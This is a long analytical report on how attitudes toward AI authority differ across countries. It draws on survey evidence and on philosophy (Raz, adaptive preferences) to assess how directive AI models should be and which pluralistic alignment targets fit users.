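$$\text{answer} = 2 + 0.5 \times \text{trust}$$

If two people both have a trust level of 4, but the one in country A answers 3 and the one in country B answers 4, a pollster who treats their answers as trust levels would wrongly conclude that people in country B trust AI more. Someone in country A would need a trust level of 6 to answer 4.

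Both rules have the same slope, 0.5, so within either country a higher answer means more trust. Having equal slopes is called metric invariance, and it is enough for studying which people in a country trust AI most. Comparing national averages requires scalar invariance, which means the starting points (here 1 and 2) must be the same too.

Researchers test whether something other than trust affects people's answers by asking several questions about the same attitude. If one country scores higher than another on the question about AI doctors but not on questions about AI teachers or advisers, something other than trust must be affecting the answers about doctors. But the test can't detect a response style that affects every question equally. If people in one country agree more with every question, their answers look exactly as they would if they trusted AI more.

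Problems with comparing survey measures across countries are common in neighbouring fields. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* notes that tests have repeatedly rejected full scalar invariance for attitudes behind two of its four measures. It advises treating countries' scores on social liberalism as a ranking rather than as exact measurements. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalysed trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions and found that some rankings changed with the scoring method.

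Research on AI attitudes can rarely test whether questions work the same way in different countries. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* reviews 51 studies that developed or adapted questionnaires, of which 16 used Turkish samples and only four were multinational. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a model with one general readiness to delegate fits their four questions well, but they fitted it to all 35 countries together, which doesn't show that the questions work the same way in Egypt and France. The World Values Survey has only one question about whether AI is good or bad, which is too few for this kind of test.

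### Democracy, wealth and education

Of the proposed explanations for differences between countries, democracy has the most detailed evidence. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined the Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, considered it less trustworthy and trusted it less.

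| Change for each extra point of democracy | No controls | All controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) |

The controls were national averages for age, gender, education, income per person, and knowledge of and training in AI. With all of them included, a country five points more democratic than another would score about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales that Kiss and Rosa-García describe as running from 1 to 7. The association remained for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness but was uncertain for trust.

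The pattern also remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which have low democracy scores and might have produced it by themselves. They found similar results with democracy scores from 2017, so the recent effects of AI on politics can't be the whole explanation.

No other national explanation has been checked as much, but 47 countries are few for an analysis with 11 predictors. Adding only the three measures of AI literacy shrank democracy's association with acceptance by about three quarters, from −0.133 to −0.034. These measures included people's ratings of their own knowledge and skill. Real familiarity with AI may make people more accepting, but a habit of choosing high answers would also raise both acceptance and self-rated skill.

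The proposed mechanisms are untested. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions or to deferring to authority may mind an opaque AI less. They also cite a study of eight European countries in which people in less fully democratic countries were more positive about AI overall, but did not differ in their trust in "AI solutions".

*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025), a separate analysis of Ipsos data published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar result. It compared attitudes in 31 countries in 2023 with national education, income and democracy. Higher levels of all three were associated with less positive views of AI, and democracy was the most reliable predictor. Howell's companion article, *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that although people in richer and better-educated countries trusted AI less, richer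 and better-educated people generally trusted it more than their compatriots did.

So wealth and education can't simply make people distrustful. Something else about rich countries must outweigh the effect of having many rich and educated people, or the samples in poorer countries must be unusually enthusiastic. Howell favours the psychological explanation that people in Western democracies rely on institutions to make dealing with strangers safe, and few institutions regulated AI in 2023. Later surveys in Europe could test this, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Howell also considers whether people in countries with weak institutions might prefer a precise algorithm to a corrupt official.

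Data from the World Values Survey suggest that it is too simple to call rich democracies the most sceptical. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the survey's 24 countries by people's values, leaving out their opinions of AI.

| Group | Had heard of AI and judged it | Favourable among those who judged it | Favourable, counting those who had not heard of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5% | 65.7% | About 54% |
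| Ten mixed countries, such as Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Peru | 87.0% | 57.3% | About 50% |
| Ten more secular countries, such as Sweden, Japan, Canada and the United States | 94.2% | 61.0% | About 57% |

The last column is approximate because it is the product of the two before it. All three columns leave out people who answered "don't know". The most secular group, which includes most of the rich countries, is the second most favourable among people with an opinion and the most favourable when people who had never heard of AI are also counted. Nigeria and Kenya are in the least favourable group, though surveys of internet users often make such countries look enthusiastic.

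The fear survey didn't support an explanation based on national wealth or institutions either. Dong and colleagues compared fear of AI in each job with 11 national measures, including income per person, the rule of law, religiosity and Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. None of the correlations was statistically significant. With 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate one.

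Response styles might also reconcile this result with the findings on democracy, though nobody has tested this. If people in less democratic countries like AI more and also tend to choose high numbers, both tendencies would raise their acceptance scores. But liking AI would lower their fear scores while choosing high numbers would raise them, so the two effects could cancel out.

### Religion, history and exposure

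Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, look for explanations in history, religion and exposure to machines. They argue that Buddhism and Shinto, a Japanese religion in which divinity lives throughout nature, allow that nonhuman things can have spirits, so a robot can be part of the natural world. Over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Christianity and Judaism, by contrast, place humans above other beings, so a clever machine may seem like a rival.

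The low fear of AI in Japan and China fits this account, as does the discomfort with robots in the mostly Catholic Philippines. India fits less well, because fear was high there even though many Hindus also see divinity in animals, rivers and objects. Islam gives humans a special place too. That would fit Saudi Arabia's high fear, but not its high willingness or the favourable views in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

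Yam and colleagues acknowledge that direct comparisons between East and West have produced mixed results. Their religious account is also mainly about whether people accept machines as fellow beings, for example by holding funerals for robot dogs. People who do so would not necessarily accept a machine's judgement, such as its financial advice.

According to Stanford HAI, researchers expected European Americans to want more control over AI and Chinese people to want more connection with it, with African Americans in between. Dong and colleagues cite the resulting study as finding that Chinese people did care less about control and more about connection. Caring less about control could make delegating to AI easier, but wanting connection with AI is weak evidence that people would delegate to it.

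Exposure to AI is better supported as an explanation for differences between individuals than for differences between countries. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* reports a study of Arab and British participants. In both groups, people who considered themselves more competent with AI thought it did more for their well-being. But Arab participants were much more positive than British ones. Many people in rich countries use AI every day, yet worry about it is still widespread there, so exposure alone can't explain the differences between countries.

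### Strict norms, scarce services and trust in institutions

Yankouskaya and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences in willingness. One is cultural tightness, or how strictly a society enforces its norms and punishes people who break them. They suggest that tighter societies, which they say include Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China, prefer decisions that follow formal rules and may therefore find AI more legitimate. In looser societies such as France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, people may put more weight on personal and professional judgement.

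Yankouskaya and colleagues didn't test this idea, and other evidence offers it little support. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between looseness and fear of AI. One study that Yankouskaya and colleagues cite when they introduce the idea points the other way, according to its title, which says that tightness increases people's preference for control when they work with AI. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*, by Sui, Shen and Zhou, used more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, and found that tightness made people less keen on humanlike AI services. An AI doctor with a face and a friendly manner might then be less welcome in a tight society, even if its rules appealed to people.

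A shortage of doctors may help explain India, since people who can't see a human doctor may accept an AI one even if they fear it. But it doesn't appear to be the main reason for the national differences, because countries would then differ more about the AI doctor than about the AI companion. A country's typical distance from the average was 12.0 percentage points for the doctor and 12.7 for the companion. It was largest for the mental-health adviser, at 16.2 points. This fits better with another suggestion by Yankouskaya and colleagues, that people turn to AI where there is a stigma attached to discussing mental health with a person, though a shortage of therapists could produce the same result.

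Trust in institutions could affect acceptance of AI in two opposite ways, which Flanders and Nungsari call stewardship and substitution. In stewardship, people accept AI because they trust their government or hospital to use it responsibly. In substitution, they accept it because they expect a machine to treat them better than officials who take bribes. If both high and low trust can lead to acceptance, almost any national average will fit the theory.

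The World Values Survey data contain hints of stewardship. In two of the three groups of countries, people who had more confidence in their institutions were more favourable to AI, other values being equal. But the survey didn't ask whether respondents wanted AI to assist an institution or replace it. Flanders and Nungsari propose an experiment that would describe the same technology to everyone but vary who runs it, who benefits and whether a human oversees it. If substitution matters, people who distrust the courts should prefer an AI that replaces a judge to an AI that advises one.

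They also found that people who think science and technology make the world better are usually more favourable to AI. This was the strongest predictor overall, but its strength varied. A one-standard-deviation increase in optimism about science was associated with a 14-point higher chance of a favourable view in the secular group and an 8-point higher chance in the mixed group. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco showed no clear association, although people there were the most favourable to AI. A campaign that presented AI as scientific progress might therefore persuade people in Sweden but have little effect in Egypt.

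### How much a country tells us about a person

Yankouskaya and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how much nationality matters. It treats each yes-or-no answer as the result of an underlying inclination to accept AI, which depends partly on the role and on measured traits such as trust in online information. The remaining variation comes from differences between countries, between people within a country, and between one person's answers. In this kind of model, the last of these variances is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

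The paper reports an adjusted intraclass correlation of 0.52. This means that countries and people together account for 52% of the remaining variance. If V is their combined variance, then

$$\frac{V}{V + 3.29} = 0.52 \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{0.52}{0.48} \times 3.29 \approx 3.56$$

The variance between countries is 0.54, which leaves about 3.02 for people within countries. The share due to country is therefore

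$$\frac{0.54}{3.56 + 3.29} \approx 8\%$$

Differences between people in the same country account for about 44% of the variance in answers, and differences among each person's own answers account for 48%. The standard deviation between people in the same country is more than twice that between countries (1.74 against 0.74).

It may seem odd that nationality explains so little when the most and least willing countries were nearly 30 points apart even after adjustment. A simpler case shows how both can be true. Imagine two countries of equal size, where 35% of people in one and 65% in the other would accept an AI doctor. Across both, 50% would accept, and each country is 15 points from that average. The share of the variance in yes-or-no answers that comes from country is

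$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 9\%$$

Someone who guessed "no" for everyone in the first country and "yes" for everyone in the second would still be wrong about 35% of people. With 35 countries, most are much closer together than the two extremes, so nationality is usually even less informative. (This 9% describes the answers themselves, while the 8% describes the underlying inclination, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

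The 8% also isn't a measure of culture, because it includes national differences in response style, translation, sampling, clinics and governments. But it leaves out national differences that work through the measured traits. Before Yankouskaya and colleagues accounted for those traits, the variance between countries was 0.75, which would make the share roughly a tenth if the variation between people were about the same.

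In the fear survey, nationality probably explained even less, perhaps a few per cent of the variation in fear of AI in a given job. Broad values predict attitudes to AI no better. Flanders and Nungsari divided respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, such as religious traditionalists and secular liberals, but the groups explained only 0.7% of the variation in whether people thought AI was good or bad. Even in the least favourable group, 49% of those who gave an opinion thought AI was good for humanity.

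## Whether acceptance of AI authority justifies more directive models

Letting each user ask for a recommendation is much easier to justify than making a model more directive by default in countries where people seem readier to accept an AI's authority. Widespread acceptance doesn't show that a model's advice is good enough to follow, and people may accept an AI because they have nobody better to ask. A user's wishes can reasonably change a model's tone, the number of options it offers and how readily it recommends one, but arguably not how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, what it discloses or who has the final say.

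### The argument for adapting to local acceptance

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adults may choose whose guidance to follow, including a machine's.
2. Many people want a clear recommendation, and they are more common in some countries than in others.
3. A company that gives its model one style worldwide exports the norms of the people who made it.
4. Therefore, a model should be more directive by default in countries where more people accept AI's authority.

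A man who asks a friend which car to buy, and follows the advice without further research, hasn't given up his freedom. It is hard to see why he may do that with a friend but not with a chatbot. Consent has limits. Even John Locke, who based political authority on consent, held that nobody can consent to being enslaved, but taking advice about a car is nowhere near that limit.

Medicine shows how norms can be exported. In *Muslim patients in the U.S. confronting challenges regarding end-of-life and palliative care*, hospital chaplains describe American doctors who expect the patient to decide, while the patient is waiting to hear from grandparents in Saudi Arabia or Pakistan. A chatbot that always replies "Only you can decide" reflects the same expectation, which is fairly new even in the West. Igel and Lerner (2016), in *Moving Past Individual and “Pure” Autonomy*, describe how Western medicine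 moved within about half a century from letting doctors decide to deciding in partnership with patients, and then towards involving families.

But a family that decides together has not asked a machine to decide for it. Telling the patient to have the operation bypasses the grandparents just as much as telling her the choice is hers alone. Asking who else is involved would serve her better than a more directive style. The company's staff would also be choosing a directive default for Saudi Arabia based on their own idea of what Saudis want.

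### What patients want from their doctors

Some of the most relevant evidence on whether countries differ in their demand for directive advice comes from cancer care. *Decisional control preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (2018) reports a survey of 1,490 patients in 11 countries. It found that 44% of them wanted to make decisions themselves, 33% wanted to share them, and 23% preferred a passive role, in which the doctor, the family or both decide. Patients in India, Jordan and France were more likely to prefer a passive role, with odds ratios of 4.34, 3.41 and 3.27.

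An odds ratio of 4.34 sounds enormous, but it needn't mean that most Indian patients want someone else to decide. Suppose that 15% of patients in the comparison group prefer a passive role. The share in India would then be

$$\frac{4.34 \times 0.15/0.85}{1 + 4.34 \times 0.15/0.85} \approx 43\%$$

Even then, a model that decided for every Indian patient would give 57% of them a role they didn't want. Too much direction is also harder to fix than too little, because a user who gets only a recommendation may never learn what the model left out, while a user who gets a list of options can ask for a recommendation.

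France is on the list, but French people were among the least willing to give AI a professional role in the 35-country survey, which is a reason not to treat deference to doctors as deference to AI. Some passive patients leave decisions to their families and may not want direction from any expert. In what appears to be a fuller analysis that included education and physical condition, only patients in Jordan stood out as more passive, while those in Singapore, Brazil and South Africa were less often passive. Better-educated patients were also less likely to prefer a passive role.

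Another survey, *Who Decides* (2018), found important differences within countries. It asked about 290 middle-aged city dwellers in each of Australia, China, India, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and the United States to consider six illnesses of varying seriousness. In every country, people who wanted more say in medical decisions wanted their families to have less. *Who Decides* cautions doctors against relying on stereotypes about East and West. Its findings fit the earlier estimate that nationality accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in willingness to give AI a role.

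Patients may also want different things at different stages of a decision. *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making* found that, in a sample of Chinese cancer patients, almost three quarters strongly wanted to receive information and discuss the options, but nearly two thirds had little wish to control the final decision. If a company took the second figure as acceptance of authority and made its model give Chinese users short verdicts, many of those users would lose the explanation and discussion they wanted.

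All these patients were answering questions about doctors or relatives, and many were seriously ill. Their answers may be weak evidence of how people want a chatbot to advise them on a tax return.

### Raz's test for legitimate authority

Whether people should follow a model is a different question from whether they will. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer to the equivalent question about governments. His *The Problem of Authority* examines what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His "service conception" holds that authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) and Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) set out three conditions.

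| Condition | What it requires | A chatbot that would fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal justification | People act better on their own reasons by following the authority than by judging for themselves | One whose tax advice is worse than the user's own guess |
| Dependence | The authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to those people | One that recommends whichever loan earns its maker a commission |
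| Independence | Acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself | One that chooses the user's friends |

Raz also holds that a legitimate directive pre-empts a person's own reasons, meaning it replaces them rather than being weighed against them.

Imagine a market trader in Ibadan who speaks English and Yorùbá and often has to choose between two loans. By herself she picks the better loan 70% of the time. A chatbot picks it 85% of the time when she asks in English but only 60% in Yorùbá. (The figures are invented, though real models also tend to do worse in Yorùbá.) If her mistakes and the chatbot's are unrelated, the chance that the chatbot is right when the two disagree is

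$$\text{English: } \frac{0.85 \times 0.30}{0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 0.70} \approx 71\%$$

$$\text{Yorùbá: } \frac{0.60 \times 0.30}{0.60 \times 0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.70} \approx 39\%$$

In English, the woman does best by always following the chatbot. If she followed it in a random half of their disagreements, she would choose the better loan only 77.5% of the time. In Yorùbá, she does best by ignoring it. The chatbot therefore passes the normal justification test only in English, although the woman, the loans and her willingness to follow advice are the same in both languages.

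The answer also depends on the user. Her nephew knows nothing about loans and guesses correctly half the time, so he would do better by following the chatbot, even in Yorùbá. The chatbot could therefore pass Raz's test for him, but it would still be wrong four times in ten and could deserve a prominent warning. On Raz's account, authority covers only the people and subjects for which following it helps, and a national default can't account for those differences.

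Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that pre-emption goes too far when the authority is an AI, because its reasoning is opaque and it gives few signs of being out of its depth. A user may also wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything she knows. The trader might know that one lender seizes stock after a single missed payment. Lange proposes that people defer to an AI with a proven advantage unless one of four things happens:

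- The question falls outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- The AI shows systematic bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A chatbot tested only in English falls under the first exception, and perhaps the second, when someone asks it a question in Yorùbá.

National defaults can be wrong for an individual even when a model is accurate about the country. Suppose a model tells a woman in Amman to leave a medical decision to her brothers because it has learned that families there often decide together. That advice is based on facts about other Jordanians. She may be estranged from her brothers, or be the only one in the family who has read the medical reports.

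Independence limits how directive any model should be about personal matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would himself, though it would still be better for him to choose. The same may be true of deciding whom to marry or whether to move away from one's parents. A user can still ask a model what it would do and treat the answer as one opinion among several.

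Raz's theory concerns duties to obey, so it fits advice poorly. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, yet she isn't accountable to the adviser if she ignores them. The same is true of someone who ignores a chatbot. Raz's conditions are still a useful test of when following advice makes sense, even if a chatbot's advice never creates a duty.

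### Why acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient

Acceptance is not sufficient for legitimate authority, because the trader would choose worse loans by following the chatbot in Yorùbá even if she and everyone she knows trusted it completely. Acceptance does not seem necessary either, because someone who distrusts the chatbot in English would still choose better loans by following it.

Raz gives consent only a small role. According to Kirby, Raz thinks consent can't normally justify an authority that fails the other conditions, though its value as an expression of trust or loyalty may be enough when a government nearly meets them. By analogy, popularity could perhaps excuse a model that falls slightly short of its users' own judgement, but it couldn't excuse one that is much worse.

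Raz later wrote that authorities "must be knowable" to exist, meaning that the people under them must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether they are legitimate. Kirby argues that this conflicts with Raz's view that a government can have authority over citizens who will never accept its justification. Placani also criticises the condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the condition holds, a reliable model has no authority over users who can't find out that it is reliable. Few users can check a model's accuracy in their own language, and confident wording doesn't consistently indicate accuracy. A company that wanted its model to have authority in Raz's sense would then have to publish its accuracy by language and subject. Users' acceptance would still not be enough, because trust doesn't count as a reliable belief if nobody can check it.

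Even when a model passes all of these tests, its maker doesn't gain a right to press advice on people who don't want it. A sceptic might be better off following the model, but she can fairly ask to see the options and choose for herself.

### Willingness without good alternatives

The argument for adapting treats people's willingness as their own choice. Philosophers who study adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have, give a reason to question that. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Martha Nussbaum's examples include women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. She argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social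 policy.

A shortage of doctors could produce adaptive preferences. Aslam, Aftab and Janjua (2005), in *Medical Decision Making*, put the number of patients per doctor at 1,432 in Pakistan and 390 in the United States. These figures are old, and nobody has shown that such shortages cause people to accept AI doctors. Suppose two women who live far from a clinic both tell a pollster that they would accept an AI diagnosis. One would rather see a doctor but can't spend a day travelling to have a rash checked, so she has made a sensible choice among poor options. The other has come to believe that doctors aren't worth seeing, and would stay at home even if a clinic opened next door. Only the second woman's preference may be adaptive, but the pollster records the same answer from both.

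A better survey question would ask respondents whether they would choose a doctor or an AI if both were equally close and cost the same. If willingness to accept the AI fell sharply, much of the original willingness would reflect a shortage of doctors. Even that question would not detect the shortage's effect on people whose preferences had fully adapted to it.

The same distinction applies where institutions are weak. Someone who prefers an algorithm to a corrupt official may be choosing freely, but that choice doesn't show that they want the algorithm to be more forceful or that they would prefer it to an honest official.

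Some patients may defer because nobody has asked them to decide. *Patient-Reported Roles in Decision-Making Among Asian Patients With Advanced Cancer* reports a survey of 1,585 patients in five countries. The most common role was no involvement, yet 73% of patients said their role matched their preference. *Barriers of and strategies for shared decision‐making implementation* notes that Asian patients' general trust in doctors can leave them unaware that they have a part in the decision. The match between roles and preferences could also arise because doctors respond well to what patients want. And patients don't always come to prefer the role they get. In the 11-country survey, agreement between actual and preferred roles was fairly high in the United States (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but only 0.34 in Brazil.

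Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it is covert, so the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Someone who knowingly adjusts her aims to her circumstances can remain autonomous. On this view, a villager who knows there will be no doctor for years, and decides to learn how to use an AI well, has formed her preference autonomously. A model could help by mentioning alternatives its user may not know about, such as a pharmacist or a nurse who answers questions by phone.

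Directive models could also create the acceptance that companies cite to justify them. A teenager whose chatbot has always told them what to do may find a list of options strange and unhelpful. If a survey found that such users accepted a directive model ten years after a company introduced it, their acceptance would be poor evidence that the change was right.

### Is it paternalistic to discount these choices?

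If a company in San Francisco overrules an Indian woman's wish for a recommendation because she supposedly doesn't know her own mind, it is hardly treating her as an equal. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, warns that wrongly labelling a preference as adaptive risks discounting the person's capacity as a moral agent. She distinguishes two kinds of respect. One requires letting people live by their own convictions. The other concerns whether the state recognises their preferences as valuable, and a government can fail to show it without coercing anyone.

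This is a serious objection to refusing recommendations in poor countries while giving them in rich ones. It would also be odd to look for adaptive preferences only among the poor. An American who insists on making every medical decision herself may have learned to do so because her doctor changes whenever her employer changes insurers. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely, and a company can rarely tell which of its users have them.

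Nussbaum responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should secure people's capability to do important things and leave them free not to do them. A chatbot that followed this principle would give everyone the reasons and alternatives they need to decide, along with a recommendation if they ask for one. A user who wants only the recommendation can skip the rest. She has still had the chance to decide for herself, and nobody has questioned her motives for declining it.

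The objection is a much better argument for respecting individual choices than for setting national defaults. A model can honour the Indian woman's request simply by answering it. Making the model directive for all Indian users would attribute her preference to many people who never expressed it.

### Directive models where political checks are weak

Acceptance of AI tends to be higher in less democratic countries, so a company that matched how directive its models are to local acceptance could end up offering the most directive ones where courts, newspapers and opposition parties are least able to correct them. A government there might press the company to change its model's answers about a protest or a border dispute, and it would gain more from the change if users were used to following the model's instructions. This concern seems to be untested, and it depends on how far users who get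 used to following a model on recipes and homework would also follow it on politics.

Defenders of adaptation can reply that societies are entitled to govern themselves. The philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in political institutions that "in some way reflect their judgments and priorities". Defenders could extend this argument to AI models that millions of people consult every day. On this view, a foreign company that withheld the style a population wanted because it disapproved of that population's government would be acting as a guardian the population had not chosen.

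This reply is strongest where people can make a collective choice, for example through a parliament they can vote out. Where they can't, a request from the government is weak evidence of what they want, and so is an online poll. Stilz argues that the population must affirm its part in the political community and accept the procedures and values that structure it. Survey respondents who "somewhat agree" with a question about AI doctors have affirmed far less than that.

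Models may also need to defer to users on political questions, whatever country they live in. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democracy's outcomes can't fully explain its authority. If that is right, a model that reliably identified the best candidate still shouldn't tell people how to vote, because it matters that voters decide for themselves.

A model can leave voting decisions to users and still state facts plainly. If someone asked whether a documented massacre had happened and the model answered "opinions differ", it would greatly help the government responsible. Stating well-established facts plainly probably matters most in countries where other sources can't do so.

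### What can vary and what should stay fixed

These arguments suggest a division between features that a model can adapt to its user and features that it should keep for everyone.

| Feature | Adapt to the user? | In practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | Yes | Formal or casual, blunt or indirect |
| Number of options | Yes | One main suggestion or a longer comparison |
| Readiness to recommend | Yes, within the limits of accuracy | Recommends at once, or only when asked |
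| Stated confidence | No | Matches how often the model is right in that language and subject |
| Disclosure | No | Gives or offers the main reasons, risks and alternatives |
| Final say | No | The user can reject the advice or take back a delegated decision |

Matching confidence to accuracy will often require different wording in different languages. Hedges in Japanese are often just politeness, so the same standard could require Japanese answers to state doubt more explicitly than English ones.

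Making a model more directive to suit local preferences can mislead users. A confident tone may make a guess sound like knowledge, and a single suggestion can hide the alternatives. A model that gives only one suggestion should at least mention that there are others. It should also be more cautious about making recommendations in countries where it is less accurate, even if users there want to be told what to do.

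A model can offer information without forcing it on people. A patient can decline to hear her chances of survival, and a model that withholds them at her request hasn't deceived her, as long as she can change her mind. It would be different if the model withheld them because it assumed that people from her country prefer not to know, since she wouldn't have made the choice herself.

A user's stated preference is the best guide to how directive a model should be with her. A model could ask, "Would you like my recommendation, or a comparison first?" and remember the answer. Nationality might still inform a first guess about formality, where a mistake does little harm.

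### A daughter's question about her father's cancer

Suppose a woman in Singapore writes to a chatbot about her father, who is 78 and has advanced cancer. His doctor has offered more chemotherapy or care at home focused on comfort. Her brothers want chemotherapy and don't want him to know how ill he is. She is exhausted and asks the chatbot to just tell her what to do.

A model built around individual autonomy might reply that her father has a right to the truth and must decide for himself, while one adapted to a stereotype of Asian families might help her brothers keep the secret. Either response would be based on almost no information about him. *Some Unresolved Ethical Challenges in Healthcare Decision-Making* describes strong family involvement in Singapore, but also reports that hiding a diagnosis seems less acceptable than it once was and that people want to know about their own health.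 *Psychometric Evaluation of the Japanese 9-Item Shared Decision-Making Questionnaire* describes a similar change in Japan, where doctors have long made the decisions but patients are now well aware of a right to self-determination. Given these changes, a default that suited her grandparents' generation could be wrong for her father.

The division in the table lets the model give her the clear answer she wants. It could recommend that someone her father trusts, perhaps with the doctor present, ask him how much he wants to know and who he wants to make the decisions. If he says, "Tell your brother, and let him decide", the family can decide together with his blessing. If he wants the details, the family will know that. The model can recommend this gently, without listing alternatives. It can be firmer about practical matters, such as calling the care team the same night if his pain is out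 of control.

The model should be much less directive about the chemotherapy. It hasn't seen the scans, so it can't honestly tell her that treatment would give her father another six months. It can tell her to ask the doctor how likely the treatment is to help, how it would affect the time he has left, and what happens if they stop. If the model is less reliable in the language she is using, it should say so and tell her to check any medicine doses with a nurse. Raz's independence condition also arguably leaves it to her father, or the people he chooses, to decide whether a few more weeks are worth spending in hospital.

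However, the division leaves a gap in this case, because giving the user the final say protects the daughter when the life at stake is her father's. *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women* reports that how people prefer to decide for others can differ from how they want others to decide for them. The daughter might leave everything to her brothers if she were ill, while her father might be appalled at leaving his own care to them. When a user is deciding for someone else, the fixed features should therefore include finding out what that person wants if they can still say.

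## Which pluralistic alignment targets fit the evidence

The evidence best fits a model that lets each user choose how directive it is. Matching the majority preference in a country, or reproducing its population's spread of preferences, would give more people a style they don't want. A model still needs a default for users who haven't chosen, and the safest is probably to lay out the options and recommend one only if asked. This evidence is indirect, because surveys have rarely asked people how directive they want a chatbot to be.

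### Presenting every reasonable view

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Each could lead a model to respond differently to the woman who asks whether to accept a job in another city that pays 20% more when her parents are getting old.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or almost everyone would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers:

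$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers, usually in one reply. The woman would read the arguments for moving, for staying and for asking about remote work.

A developer could find the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support. Suppose 60% of respondents say she should move, 25% say she should stay, 12% suggest remote work and 3% suggest taking her parents along. A 5% threshold would remove the last suggestion, which might be the one she needs. That suggestion might pass the threshold in a survey from a country where several generations often live together.

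An Overton answer is already non-directive, because it presents a range of views and leaves the judgement to the user. A developer who uses it for all advice therefore fails users who want to be told what to do. Adding a recommendation at the end doesn't satisfy both groups, because people who wanted to think for themselves will read it too.

A window that is too wide also misleads people. Someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller needs the correct number, and other people's opinions about it would only distract from it. Sorensen and colleagues warn about false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models of the time struggled to do this.

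Overton pluralism is more useful for deciding what an answer should contain once a user has asked for options. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give such answers. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed several community-specific models and another model to merge their replies.

### Answering from a chosen perspective

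A steerably pluralistic model answers from a specified perspective, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a single value. A model told to put family first might advise the woman to stay near her parents. Sorensen and colleagues value this ability partly because many models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal Americans, and a model that can't adopt other perspectives is of little use to people who don't share those views.

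Directiveness is probably one of the easier traits to steer, because it can be specified in a plain instruction, such as "recommend first, explain afterwards", and a developer can check whether a model follows it by counting recommendations. An instruction from the user tells the model directly what she wants, but a company that infers one from her nationality will often be wrong, since nationality explained less than a tenth of the variation in willingness to give AI a role. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups invite stereotypes. Models also don't reproduce national styles consistently, since English-language personas and native-language prompts produce different advice.

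Someone also has to decide what users may change. A user could tell a model never to express uncertainty, and its stated confidence would then no longer match its accuracy.

Steering a model mainly serves the person who steers it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the term "indirect stakeholders" for people affected by a model they don't use, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with an AI. If a daughter asks a chatbot about her father's cancer treatment, he is also an indirect stakeholder, and her settings contain no information about what he wants.

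### Matching the spread of views

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, express this as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who would give it. If 60% of people in the woman's country would take the job, the model should tell her to take it in 60% of conversations and advise something else in the rest.

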